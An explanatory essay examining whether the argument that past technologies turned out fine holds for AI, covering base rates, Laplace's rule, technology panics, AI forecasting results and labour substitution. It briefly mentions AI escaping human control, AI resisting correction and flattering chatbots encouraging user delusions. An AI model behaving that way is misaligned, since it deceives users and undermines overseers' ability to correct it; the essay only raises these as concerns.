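# When the argument that past technologies turned out fine stops working for AI

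## The argument and the logic of track records

The track-record argument is the inference that artificial intelligence (AI) will turn out fine because earlier technologies, or earlier alarms about them, did. People offer it in reply to very different worries: that AI will put people out of work for good, spread faster than institutions can adjust, wear away human skills, help criminals and terrorists, or escape human control and perhaps end in human extinction. Those who accept the reply generally hold the continuity view, on which AI belongs with the railway, electricity and the computer and deserves to stand or fall by their record. Those who reject it mostly hold the discontinuity view, on which AI differs from its predecessors in ways that make the record a poor guide. (Some critics dispute the record itself, and doubt that the past was so fine.)

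People who make this argument rarely state its premises. Niall Kitson (2026) opens *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, a newspaper-style column, with a typical example. He says that every new technology has brought some "unnecessary and overblown existential panic", and his evidence is what newspapers of the 1940s wrote about the first electronic computers. They called the computer "the controlled monster" and warned that it might become "the monster in control". That did not happen, and readers are left to infer that fears about AI are overblown too.

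### Three arguments under one name

Kitson and George Pitcher both cite past alarms as evidence. In *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026), Pitcher complains of "undue AI alarmism" and finds the history of technology "littered with apocalyptic warnings". Theirs is the false-alarm argument, that people now worried about AI are probably exaggerating because earlier public warnings about new technologies did not come true. A list of false alarms has no bearing on whether AI will do anybody any good.

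The economist Tyler Cowen observes that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring, and that it was still "on net, a good thing we proceeded with the deployment of fire". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes and attacks this passage in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). Cowen treats each technology as one case and judges it by whether the good outweighed the harm in the long run. He concludes from this benefit argument that we should go ahead with AI, though the argument allows for a great deal of damage along the way.

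A third group of writers collects past predictions of catastrophe. John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade with earlier prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. H.G. Wells thought the end of "everything we call life" was close at hand, and in 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. The catastrophe argument is that AI will not destroy us either, because such predictions have failed before. But most of these predictions were about war rather than new technologies.

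These arguments support each other less than they might seem to. Fire supports the benefit argument but counts against the false-alarm argument, because the people who feared that it would burn houses down with the occupants inside were right, and it was still worth having. Mueller's example of chemical weapons raises a different problem. As Mueller notes in passing, armies almost never used them in the Second World War. The prediction failed at least partly because the belligerents held back, which is no reason to think poison gas is harmless. Anyone who moves from "people panicked about computers" to "technology has been good for us" to "so AI will not kill everyone" has changed both the evidence and the conclusion at each step.

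Extinction adds a further difficulty, because nobody would be left to record it. Any civilisation able to compile its past predictions of extinction will find that all of them failed, whether the risks it ran were tiny or large. Survival is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it looks, though near misses and smaller disasters are still informative.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone compares a new case to, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Reference class forecasting, often called the outside view, means estimating a probability from the base rate in a chosen class. The inside view, which comes more naturally, means studying the details of the new case and working out what will probably happen.

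The outside view owes its reputation largely to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who learned its value after ignoring it on a project of his own. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recounts how he assembled a team in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making for the Israeli education ministry. After about a year, he asked every member to write down how long a finished draft would take. The guesses centred on two years and all fell between one and a half and two and a half. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had fared. Fox, whose own guess was in the same range, estimated that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated the present team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, took eight more years to finish, and the ministry never used the curriculum.

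Kahneman calls the closeness of that forecast a fluke and bases the case for the outside view on general grounds. Much earlier, he and Dan Lovallo had written in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and "neglect the statistics of the past". Planners have since turned the outside view into a practical tool. Jason Collins reports in *The outside view* that forecasters of demand for rail projects typically overshoot by 51%. He also describes a database of major projects, built by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, that others can use to correct their estimates, as decision makers did for London's Crossrail. In its simplest form, the method uses the average for a class of similar cases as the forecast.

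So the track-record argument rests on a respectable method. Someone who dismisses the record of earlier technologies because AI is special is doing roughly what the curriculum team did. But Kahneman requires the reference class to be "properly chosen", which was easy for the curriculum. Fox's teams had done the same job, and the illnesses, divorces and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed them could delay the new team too. It is much less clear which earlier technologies are comparable to AI in this way.

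Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A sixty-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to the classes of sixty-year-old men, smokers and marathon runners. Each class has its own death rate, and an insurer cannot calculate which rate is the right one for him. Adding every known fact about him doesn't help, because that leaves a class with one member and no history of deaths to calculate a rate from. Hans Reichenbach discussed the problem for theories that define probability as frequency. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects the main rival theories, and that adopting a different definition of probability therefore doesn't avoid it.

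Alexander's example shows how the base rate depends on which past cases are counted. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none killed everyone, so the base rate for extinction by invention is about 0%. But a more intelligent species has also succeeded a less intelligent one about a dozen times in the human lineage, and by Alexander's account the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%. Both counts are rough, especially the second, but the contrast doesn't depend on exact figures. AI belongs in the first group because it is an invention, and it may also come to belong in the second by becoming more intelligent than its makers. The argument from past false alarms can be reversed in a similar way. Rutger Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, looks only at forecasts about AI over the past decade,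 rather than warnings about technology in general, and finds that the alarmed group has repeatedly been right while the sceptics have been wrong.

Statistics can sometimes help us choose a reference class. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for a forecaster who makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can see which groupings predict deaths well and drop the ones that do not. Advanced AI will arrive only once, so we have no set of outcomes against which to test our choice of class. Forecasters still disagree about how to choose among classes.

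### What a clean record is worth

Suppose someone settles on a class anyway and finds no case of the harm in it. For example, none of the hundred inventions caused human extinction. That does not make the chance of extinction zero, just as a surgeon's first hundred operations without a death do not show that no patient will ever die. But how far from zero is the chance?

The oldest answer is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace explained in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814; English translation 1902). Laplace supposed that, before any case has come in, the unknown chance of harm p is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. Every harmless case then counts against the high values. After n harmless cases each value of p carries a weight of (1 − p)ⁿ, and the average of p under those weights is

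1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2).

That average is the chance that the next case will be harmful. For n = 100, it is 1/102, or about 1%. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He assumed that history began five thousand years ago and put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1.

A second answer, from medicine, estimates how high the risk could be. If the chance of harm is p, then the chance of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. If the true risk were higher than that, the clean run would have had less than a one in twenty chance of happening. This "rule of three" gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% after a hundred clean cases and 0.3% after a thousand. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to use it when reporting new operations with no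 deaths and no complications. Drug-safety specialists apply it to side effects that no trial participant suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators expect them to, although the rule can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is.

Neither number deserves much trust. Laplace's starting assumption treats a 90% chance of extinction as no less likely than a 1% chance, which nobody would believe of an ordinary invention like the bicycle. It in effect adds two imaginary cases to the record, one harmless and one harmful, and the whole 1% comes from the harmful one. Another standard starting assumption adds only half a harmful case, which gives 0.5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much this choice matters when no harm has yet occurred. Its example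 is a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound at 1.8%. But radiologists already know that the old agent causes such reactions in about 15 patients in 10,000, and building that knowledge into the starting assumption lowers the bound to 0.11% and the best estimate to 0.022%. Winkler and his co-authors advise being candid about everything one knows instead of relying on a supposedly neutral formula. For AI, following this advice could lower or raise the estimate, because most people start out thinking inventions are very unlikely to exterminate us, but some have specific reasons to think AI is more likely to.

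The number of cases is also uncertain, since Alexander's hundred is a round figure. If only twenty inventions have changed human life deeply enough to compare with AI, Laplace's rule gives 1 in 22, or 4.5%, and the upper bound under the same starting assumption rises to 13%. The count of harmful cases is zero only because the harm in question is extinction, and under a milder definition of harm it would be above zero.

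This arithmetic also assumes that every technology has the same chance of harm, which we can gradually learn from the record. Laplace noted that if a coin keeps landing heads, one may reasonably suspect that something in it favours heads. But if someone swaps in a different coin before every throw, the earlier results are no guide to the next one, and Laplace thought it senseless to count them. The continuity and discontinuity views disagree about whether AI is another throw of the same coin or a new coin, so putting AI into the formula as case n + 1 already assumes the continuity view.

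Even under that assumption, the record is less reassuring than people who cite it might expect. With more than eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to over 80 million expected deaths. Much of technology's good record comes from correcting mistakes, as when a country discovers that a pesticide is poisonous, bans it, compensates the victims and does better next time. Nobody would be left to correct a mistake that caused extinction. Small extinction risks also add up. If each new technology carried a fixed 1% chance of ending humanity, a civilisation that introduced seventy of them would be about as likely to perish as to survive. None of this proves that AI is not worth the risk, since forgoing it would leave uncured any diseases it would have helped to cure. But a hundred good outcomes out of a hundred is not by itself a reason to stop thinking about the risk of the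 next technology.

### The chicken and the sunrise

The arithmetic assumes that past cases can tell us about future ones. David Hume questioned this assumption in the eighteenth century, and Bertrand Russell's chapter *On Induction* (1912) gives a short modern statement of the problem. If asked why we expect the future to resemble the past, we say that it always has. Russell answers that this is experience of "past futures", times that were once in the future but have now passed, while the question is about "future futures". Arguing from one to the other assumes the principle in dispute. Russell concludes that experience can neither prove nor refute the principle of induction.

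Hume's problem of induction, if accepted in full, undermines the prediction that AI will go badly as much as the prediction that it will go well. It also undermines the expectation that bread will nourish us at our next meal. It therefore helps neither side, and invoking it only against forecasts one dislikes is unfair.

Russell's chicken is a more useful example. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life until the day he wrings its neck. Suppose he kills it after a hundred feedings. By Laplace's rule, the chicken could put its chance of being fed that morning at 101 in 102, higher than on any morning before. Its data are sound, but it doesn't know why the man feeds it. If he is fattening it for the table, he feeds it for the same reason he will kill it, and each meal brings its death closer.

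Laplace used the count of past sunrises to put the odds that the sun would rise tomorrow at 1,826,214 to 1. He immediately added that the odds are "incomparably greater" for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons and sees that nothing can at present stop it. Russell describes something that could stop it, a collision with a large body that ended the earth's rotation. An astronomer who saw such a body coming would have good reason to disregard the count. Knowledge of the cause overrides the count, whether it justifies far more confidence or far less.

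Russell gives another example that fits technology even better. The rule that "unsupported bodies in air fall" has a long record, but balloons and aeroplanes are exceptions to it. They still obey the law of gravitation and the laws of motion, which explain both why most things fall and why these fly. "New technologies turn out fine" seems to be a similar rule, summarizing many cases without giving the reasons for them. Someone who knows only the rule can't tell whether the next technology will be an exception. Knowing why earlier technologies turned out fine would at least let them check whether the same reasons apply.

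### The protective-mechanism test

A run of good outcomes, then, supports a prediction only while whatever caused the run persists. That cause is the protective mechanism, and it yields a test for any claim that AI will be fine because something earlier was:

1. What produced the good outcome in the past cases?
2. Does AI leave that cause in place?
3. What does the evidence from AI itself show so far?

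A difference between AI and earlier technologies defeats the track-record argument only if it removes the mechanism that protected people in the past. Critics often list differences, such as that AI writes prose, that it runs on specialised chips, and that a handful of companies build the most capable systems. But every technology was new in some way when it arrived, so a list of differences is not enough. Suppose displaced workers recovered in the past because new kinds of work appeared that people did better than machines. In that case, AI's ability to write prose would hardly matter, but it would matter a great deal if AI could also do the new work as soon as it appeared.

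Defenders of the argument also have to say what made past technologies turn out fine, which is awkward because there are often several possible explanations. The nuclear war Morgenthau warned of did not come, and the reason could be deterrence, diplomacy, the caution of individual officers or plain luck. Deterrence would carry over to AI only if there were somebody to deter, and luck would not carry over at all. In some cases, the warning itself prevented the harm. Before 2000, programmers feared that software storing the year as two digits would fail at the turn of the century. Little went wrong, in large part because they had spent years repairing it. Anyone who counts this as a false alarm and concludes that such warnings are safe to ignore is dismissing the kind of warning that led to the repairs.

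If AI removes a protective mechanism, we lose one reason for confidence, but disaster does not necessarily follow. Another safeguard may do the same job, perhaps one that nobody needed before. A mechanism can also survive in principle but work too slowly or too weakly to help the people concerned. The test therefore needs evidence from AI itself, such as what has happened to the employment of people whose tasks AI can do, or how AI systems behave when someone tries to correct them. Even this evidence is limited when it comes early, because the systems that produced it may be much less capable than the ones that cause the worry.

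Displaced weavers found new work through a different mechanism from the one that kept poison gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, so the test has to be applied to each worry separately. A difference between AI and past technologies that defeats the argument about control may not affect the argument about jobs.

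## The case for trusting the record

### A century of panics

Much of the continuity view's appeal comes from past panics over new media. In 1941 Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, published a study of several hundred children. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". The psychologist Amy Orben (2020) retells the story in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* and remarks that many parents today would welcome radio dramas if they replaced the phone. People had similar fears about novels in the eighteenth century and, after radio, about comic books, television, video games and social media.

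Orben divides the cycle into four stages. In the first, panic creation, a new device takes up enough of children's time to worry adults, who connect it with a problem already in the news, such as juvenile delinquency in the 1950s or teenage depression today. Many people also think that technology drives society and that society can do little to steer it, which contributes to the panic. In one survey, 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. In the second stage, political outsourcing, politicians win headlines by standing up for children and leave scientists to find a solution. In the third, wheel reinvention, researchers have no theory that carries over from the last device, so they start again by asking whether the new one harms children in general. They take years to reach better questions about which children and what content. In the fourth,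 a newer technology arrives before the researchers have finished, and people start worrying about that instead.

On this account, panics recur because they bring politicians publicity and researchers funding and prestige, and because hardly anybody carries the lessons forward. The policy analyst Adam Thierer, who wrote a long study of "technopanics" in 2013, also blamed nostalgia, the news media's preference for bad news, and interest groups that profit from fear. Protzko and Schooler suggest that panics recur partly because adults distrust whatever they did not grow up with. Some psychologists go further. *Avoiding Irrelevance*, a paper on technophobia in psychology, makes the false-alarm argument in its purest form: as people adopt a technology en masse, the early concerns turn out to be "overinflated and then inaccurate".

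Orben's own history supports that conclusion less than one might expect. She finds that evidence never settled any of these fears and that society moved on to the next device. Studies found that television did not make children more aggressive, but its critics were unmoved, and a US task force later named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour. The comic-book scare came closer to a test. Adolescent aggression remained a problem after comics were restricted, so comics were probably not its main cause. But in most of the other cases we know only that people stopped worrying, which they might have done even if they were right to worry.

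Orben doesn't think we can relax either. She cites the philosopher David Collingridge's warning that by the time a technology's bad effects become visible, society has built so much around it that control is slow and expensive. The University of Cambridge more recently reported that she and a colleague complained that research on digital harms moves too slowly for governments to hold technology companies to account. A society caught in Orben's cycle will raise false alarms and may fail to confirm true ones in time. Protzko and Schooler make no claim about whether any given technology is harmful. Adults' distrust of unfamiliar things would explain their fear of a dangerous invention as well as a harmless one.

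The history shows that public alarm is weak evidence of harm, because alarm follows almost any new medium that children enjoy. But it provides little evidence about different kinds of danger, such as the possibility that AI could take over the economy or be used to design a virus, which nobody feared from radio.

### The economic record

Historical figures exist for wages and output but not for children's character, so economic history offers firmer reassurance. In 2015 the economic historians Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth traced anxieties about technology back to the Industrial Revolution, when critics expected machines to take people's work and degrade the work that remained. Living standards rose enormously in the long run. The three historians thought permanent mass unemployment very unlikely this time as well, though they accepted that the transition could be painful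 for some workers.

In *Will AI Destroy the World?* (2026), the economist Jeffrey Miron applies the same record to the risk of extinction. After listing warnings from prominent AI researchers, Miron answers, "We have heard this before." In 1946 a committee of atomic scientists led by Einstein warned that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". In the 1960s people expected automation to cause mass unemployment, but new industries emerged and living standards rose. Miron concludes that catastrophic predictions "overestimate harms and underestimate adaptation". This time might be different, but Miron would bet against it.

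Miron's other four examples do not fit the conclusion. Ken Olsen, who founded a computer company, saw no reason anyone would want a computer at home. Clifford Stoll dismissed online commerce, Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share. All four men underestimated a new technology rather than raising an alarm about it, so anyone who learns from their mistakes should expect AI to matter more than sceptics think. The nuclear example is not much better, because the weapons still exist and the danger has not passed.

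Automation is the only case in which people feared a harm, the technology spread and the harm did not occur. Miron attributes this to "adaptation" but doesn't explain how it works or whether it would work again, so a reader who doubts that AI resembles the machines of the 1960s can't check whether it would prevent harm from AI.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had supplied much of the missing explanation a year earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*. They describe today's AI systems, predict how AI will develop in the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so a normal technology can still bring enormous change. They oppose the tendency of both utopians and doomsayers to treat AI as something like a separate species that might become superintelligent, meaning far more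 capable than people.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case starts with how a laboratory result comes to change the way people live. Economists usually divide this process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two, and Narayanan illustrates the resulting four stages with software in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*. In the first stage, invention, researchers develop new methods and capabilities, such as large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In the second, innovation, companies turn a capability into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In the third, early adoption, individuals learn to make simple apps with it. In the fourth, adaptation, organisations, laws and industries adjust to what has become possible.

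Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) gives an example from early adoption. For nearly a year, OpenAI had offered models that reason at length before answering, but hardly anybody used them until GPT-5 began to select them automatically. Adaptation can be even slower because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the drawbacks.

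In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, people feel the benefits and risks of AI when somebody deploys it, and a more capable model in a laboratory changes little by itself. Managers, regulators, insurers, courts and customers stand between the model and the harm, and each has a chance to refuse, delay or correct its use. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI leaves this protection in place because most of the limits on its effects lie outside the technology. An AI system that improved its own design would not, by doing so, retrain a hospital's staff or change the law on medical liability. So they expect slow effects even if AI starts to improve itself, without assuming that progress will stall.

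This is a much stronger argument than counting past successes, because we can check each step of a causal account and see what would make it fail. For example, if AI systems could do the work of adaptation themselves, by redesigning a firm's procedures and training its staff, diffusion might speed up a great deal. If a system could do damage while its developers were still testing it, the checks at deployment would come too late.

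But the argument is also hard to test by watching AI improve. In the same guide, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers disappointed by GPT-5 that this is no reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough tomorrow would be no reason to abandon it. This is consistent, since their claim is about what happens after invention. But it means the evidence has to come from deployment, where even the current speed of diffusion is in dispute. They concede that if they are wrong, they will probably be entirely wrong.

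The label "normal technology" has misled people. A legal scholar predicts in a Jotwell review that it will provoke "constructive misinterpretation", and Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They do not mean that AI is harmless. Cars and social media were normal technologies, and both had social effects that few people foresaw. Chatbots have already had such effects, including the popularity of AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage in users. The election manipulation that many predicted has not materialised. Narayanan and Kapoor think technical progress is easier to predict than social effects. Their example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster with a very different view of AI. His 2021 predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but his predictions about its social impact mostly were not.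 They therefore recommend building resilience, the capacity to absorb unforeseen harms, over relying on forecasts.

They also decline to look very far ahead. They say someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Citing them as authority for the claim that AI will turn out fine therefore goes beyond what they wrote. They argue that it can turn out well if people work to make it so, and they describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction".

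Slow diffusion does not protect against everything, either. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but rejected their argument about risk. In May 2026, they replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the two arguments rest on different grounds. An attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", so their argument about misuse relies on defenders keeping pace with attackers and on society's resilience. Slow diffusion, the best causal argument for the continuity view, thus covers employment but not crime or terrorism.

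### A prediction that could fail

Narayanan and Kapoor have made at least one prediction that could prove wrong within the next few years. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and use simple software. Their reason is "irreducible error", the part of an outcome that nobody could predict from the available information. They think good teams already forecast nearly as accurately as this error allows, so vast amounts of calculation would not give AI the large advantage it has in chess.

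Scott Alexander objects that evolution never selected humans for accuracy in forecasting contests, so it would be a strange coincidence if we had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that they never meant a biological maximum. People forecast with polls, statistics, training and computers, and get better at it as these improve. Alexander nonetheless calls the prediction "a great test case" in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), and admits he has not found a decisive refutation. He argues that if AI only matches the best human forecasters, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about other skills too, such as persuasion and research, but if it goes far beyond them, we should expect AI to far exceed humans in other skills as well.

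The closest match to their wording comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots. The professionals have three days for each question and can see and discuss each other's forecasts. The bots cannot see them. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability),

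where both probabilities are those given to what actually happened. If the professionals gave it 80% and the bots 65.5%, the score is about −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest figures on 1 December.

| Season | Bots' average score | Statistically significant human lead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
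| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

When Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in April 2025, the human professionals were well ahead of the bots and about to extend their lead, but a year later that lead had almost disappeared. A score of −0.26 corresponds to the bots giving a probability of 79.8% where the professionals gave 80%. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

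Other contests have had similar results. When de Neufville (2026) checked the summer standings of the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, in August for *Tetlock Among the Machines*, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such results to exhibition matches. The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that in July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, and that one ranked above them for the first time on questions drawn from prediction markets and similar platforms.

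*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, disputes the comparison. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the people who made them worked largely alone. Teams do better than individuals, and the prediction is mainly about teams. Good Judgment also suspects that some systems merely copy the market. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions. Dominus (2026) tested the ForecastBench entrants against those prices in August and found that none of them, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the prices.

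*AIA Forecaster* (2025), an earlier paper, describes an AI system that did worse than the market consensus on a hard set of questions. Yet combining the system's forecasts with the market's did better than the market alone, so the price must have left out some information that the system's forecasts captured. This counts against the idea that the market may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, which Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning would suggest if neither people nor machines can beat it.

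So the prediction still stands in December 2026, but only just. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November, Alexander goes a little further and says that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top humans on traditional questions but are weaker on conditional ones, such as what would happen to the economy if a particular party won. Narayanan and Kapoor's theory allows for AI to equal human teams, but a clear and repeated lead over them would refute it. We can't yet tell from the Metaculus scores whether such a lead is coming, because the change between spring and summer was too small to distinguish from chance. Many of the Metaculus questions were also about things other than geopolitics, such as petrol prices or Tesla's deliveries.

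The prediction could become impossible to disprove. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make human forecasters better too, and a human team that relies on AI for most of its research will never fall far behind AI. The test therefore needs a limit on which tools count as "simple". A clear win for AI would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's broader claim that human ability is already near the limit in most real-world tasks. It would not refute their account of diffusion, since institutions would still have to decide to consult the AI and act on its advice.

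### Claims of exception

Someone unpersuaded by any particular mechanism can still defend the continuity view on general grounds. People have said that one technology after another was different from those before it. In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, thought radio worse than any earlier medium because "no locks will keep this intruder out". Orben's quotations show that Gruenberg knew the history, since the same article lists the cinema, the car, the telephone, sensational newspapers and cheap paperbacks as earlier causes of parental alarm. Knowing about past false alarms did not prevent another one. The difference she pointed to was real, since radio did enter the home in a way that the cinema did not, but it didn't matter very much.

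Claims that a technology is unprecedented are easy to make. The person who points out a new feature gets attention, and few people hold them to account decades later if they were wrong. Enthusiasts make such claims as readily as critics do, and the claims can harm everybody else. An essay published by O'Reilly, the technology publisher, criticizes how the idea that AI is unprecedented has shaped investment, government policy and economic expectations, and asks what happens if the idea is wrong.

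Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 1,000 new technologies really do break with the past, and that people say so about all 20 and about 80% of the other 980. They will have made the claim 804 times and been right 20 times, so hearing it raises the chance that a technology is exceptional only from 2% to about 2.5%. Now suppose that critics must show that the new technology removes a protective mechanism, and that they can do this for all 20 exceptions but only 5% of the rest. Of their 69 successful claims, 20 (29%) will be right. This is why it is reasonable to ignore a bare assertion that AI is different, but not a specific argument that it removes a protective mechanism.

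The weak point is the claim that people are usually wrong when they call a technology an exception. That impression comes from famous mistakes, which people remember because they are funny. Trusting precedent has also served forecasters of AI badly on one question, how fast the technology improves. Alexander reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, and cites their forecast in the summer of 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

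## The case that AI falls outside the record

Critics of the track-record argument make two independent points. The first is that a few false alarms prove very little about any new danger. The second is that AI lacks the features that kept people safe from earlier technologies.

### What coffee proves

In 2024 Scott Alexander read a social-media thread about old fears that coffee would cause all kinds of trouble. Its conclusion was that AI will be safe because we now know coffee is. Alexander compared this to inferring that AI is a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. He had met the argument many times, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee. He always answered that other fears had come true, and the people making the argument always seemed surprised.

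He considered two better arguments that people might mean, but neither explains why the coffee example is relevant. The first, that most technologies go well, doesn't cover overpopulation, which is not a technology. The second, that the world has never yet ended, doesn't fit either, because those who feared overpopulation expected many deaths rather than everybody's, and mass death does happen, as in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

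Alexander then noticed that he had once admired an argument of the same form. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about advanced AI, points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning to anyone sure that superintelligence is impossible. But Rutherford's mistake shows only that people were wrong about one thing and so may be wrong about another, so it is unclear what either example could prove.

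A single case can show that something is possible. The fear of coffee shows that a fear can be groundless, and Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power shows that an expert can wrongly rule something out. Such cases refute only people who are completely certain, and hardly anybody in the debate about AI is. They need not make anyone else less confident, since you can know that people win the lottery and still be very confident that you won't.

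The coffee example can also remind people of the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and of the rule that people often worry about nothing. But people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco, which killed a great many of them, and lead in petrol, which poisoned children. Anyone who relies on the rule has to show that groundless panics are more common than neglected dangers. Alexander thinks nobody has done this and perhaps nobody could, though he concedes that requiring it would rule out most public debate.

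A defender might object that tobacco is irrelevant because the argument is about dangers that people did fear. How often such fears come true is indeed a different question from how often dangers go unnoticed. But the objection doesn't apply to leaded petrol, which some scientists warned about in the 1920s.

On the most generous reading, coffee is one piece of evidence among many, like the quality of Russia's tanks in a forecast of who will win a war. Its weight depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose, for illustration, that either 80% or 50% of alarms are false, and we don't know which. If we pick an alarm at random and it proves false, the odds in favour of 80% rise by a factor of 1.6. If we pick ten at random and all prove false, the odds rise about 110-fold. But if somebody went looking for a false alarm and found one, as with the coffee thread, the odds hardly move, because a determined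 searcher would have found one either way.

Coffee is a poor example for the argument that past technologies turned out fine. Kings and queens feared that people would plot revolution in coffee houses, and coffee-house politics did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

Alexander ends by admitting he still does not know what people who use the argument are thinking. His criticism rules out anecdotes as evidence, including Russell's. It does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why technologies take effect slowly, and it would not answer a fair survey of past alarms, if anybody carried one out. To answer those, a critic has to say what is different about AI.

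### Which differences matter

The most important possible difference between AI and past technologies is that AI may substitute for human thinking in general. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes how machines took over farm work. Better ploughs made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then did whole parts of the job, which left farmers free to do more of the rest. If machines do 90% of the work, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%. Eventually tractors and combine harvesters did nearly everything, and farming went from employing most of the population to employing a few per cent of it. People moved to factories and later to offices.

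Amodei argues that each past machine did only a small part of what people can do, so displaced workers could always move to other work. He expects AI to be good at the new jobs as well, which would remove that option and make AI "a general labor substitute for humans". He also doesn't expect people to keep the leftover 10% for long, because developers look for whatever a model does badly, collect examples and train the next model on them.

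Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. In late 2025 they signed a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, who had published a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The statement defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems that learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that until such systems exist, people who lose one task to AI can probably switch to another. They also agree that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, AI would not be a normal technology, because it would be better than people at switching tasks. They disagree about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers cannot build strong AGI in a laboratory, and that the need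 for real-world experience will limit how fast it develops.

Amodei has since softened his position. Fortune (2026) reported in May that he had cited the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century observation that greater efficiency can increase demand, to suggest that AI might multiply jobs. He also cited Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the slowest part of a system limits the whole. By that reasoning, the part of a job that AI cannot do becomes more important. He added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. But he had already conceded in January that speed alone doesn't refute the track-record argument about jobs, because it makes the transition more painful without preventing an eventual recovery.

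A reader's comment on the newsletter Transformer argues that past recoveries depended on new industries that needed workers and on widely shared gains, and that AI weakens both. But the reader also observes that AI threatens lawyers, academics and doctors, who have far more influence over laws and newspapers than the Luddites had. This difference strengthens the old protections, because a threatened profession with good political connections can slow a technology down.

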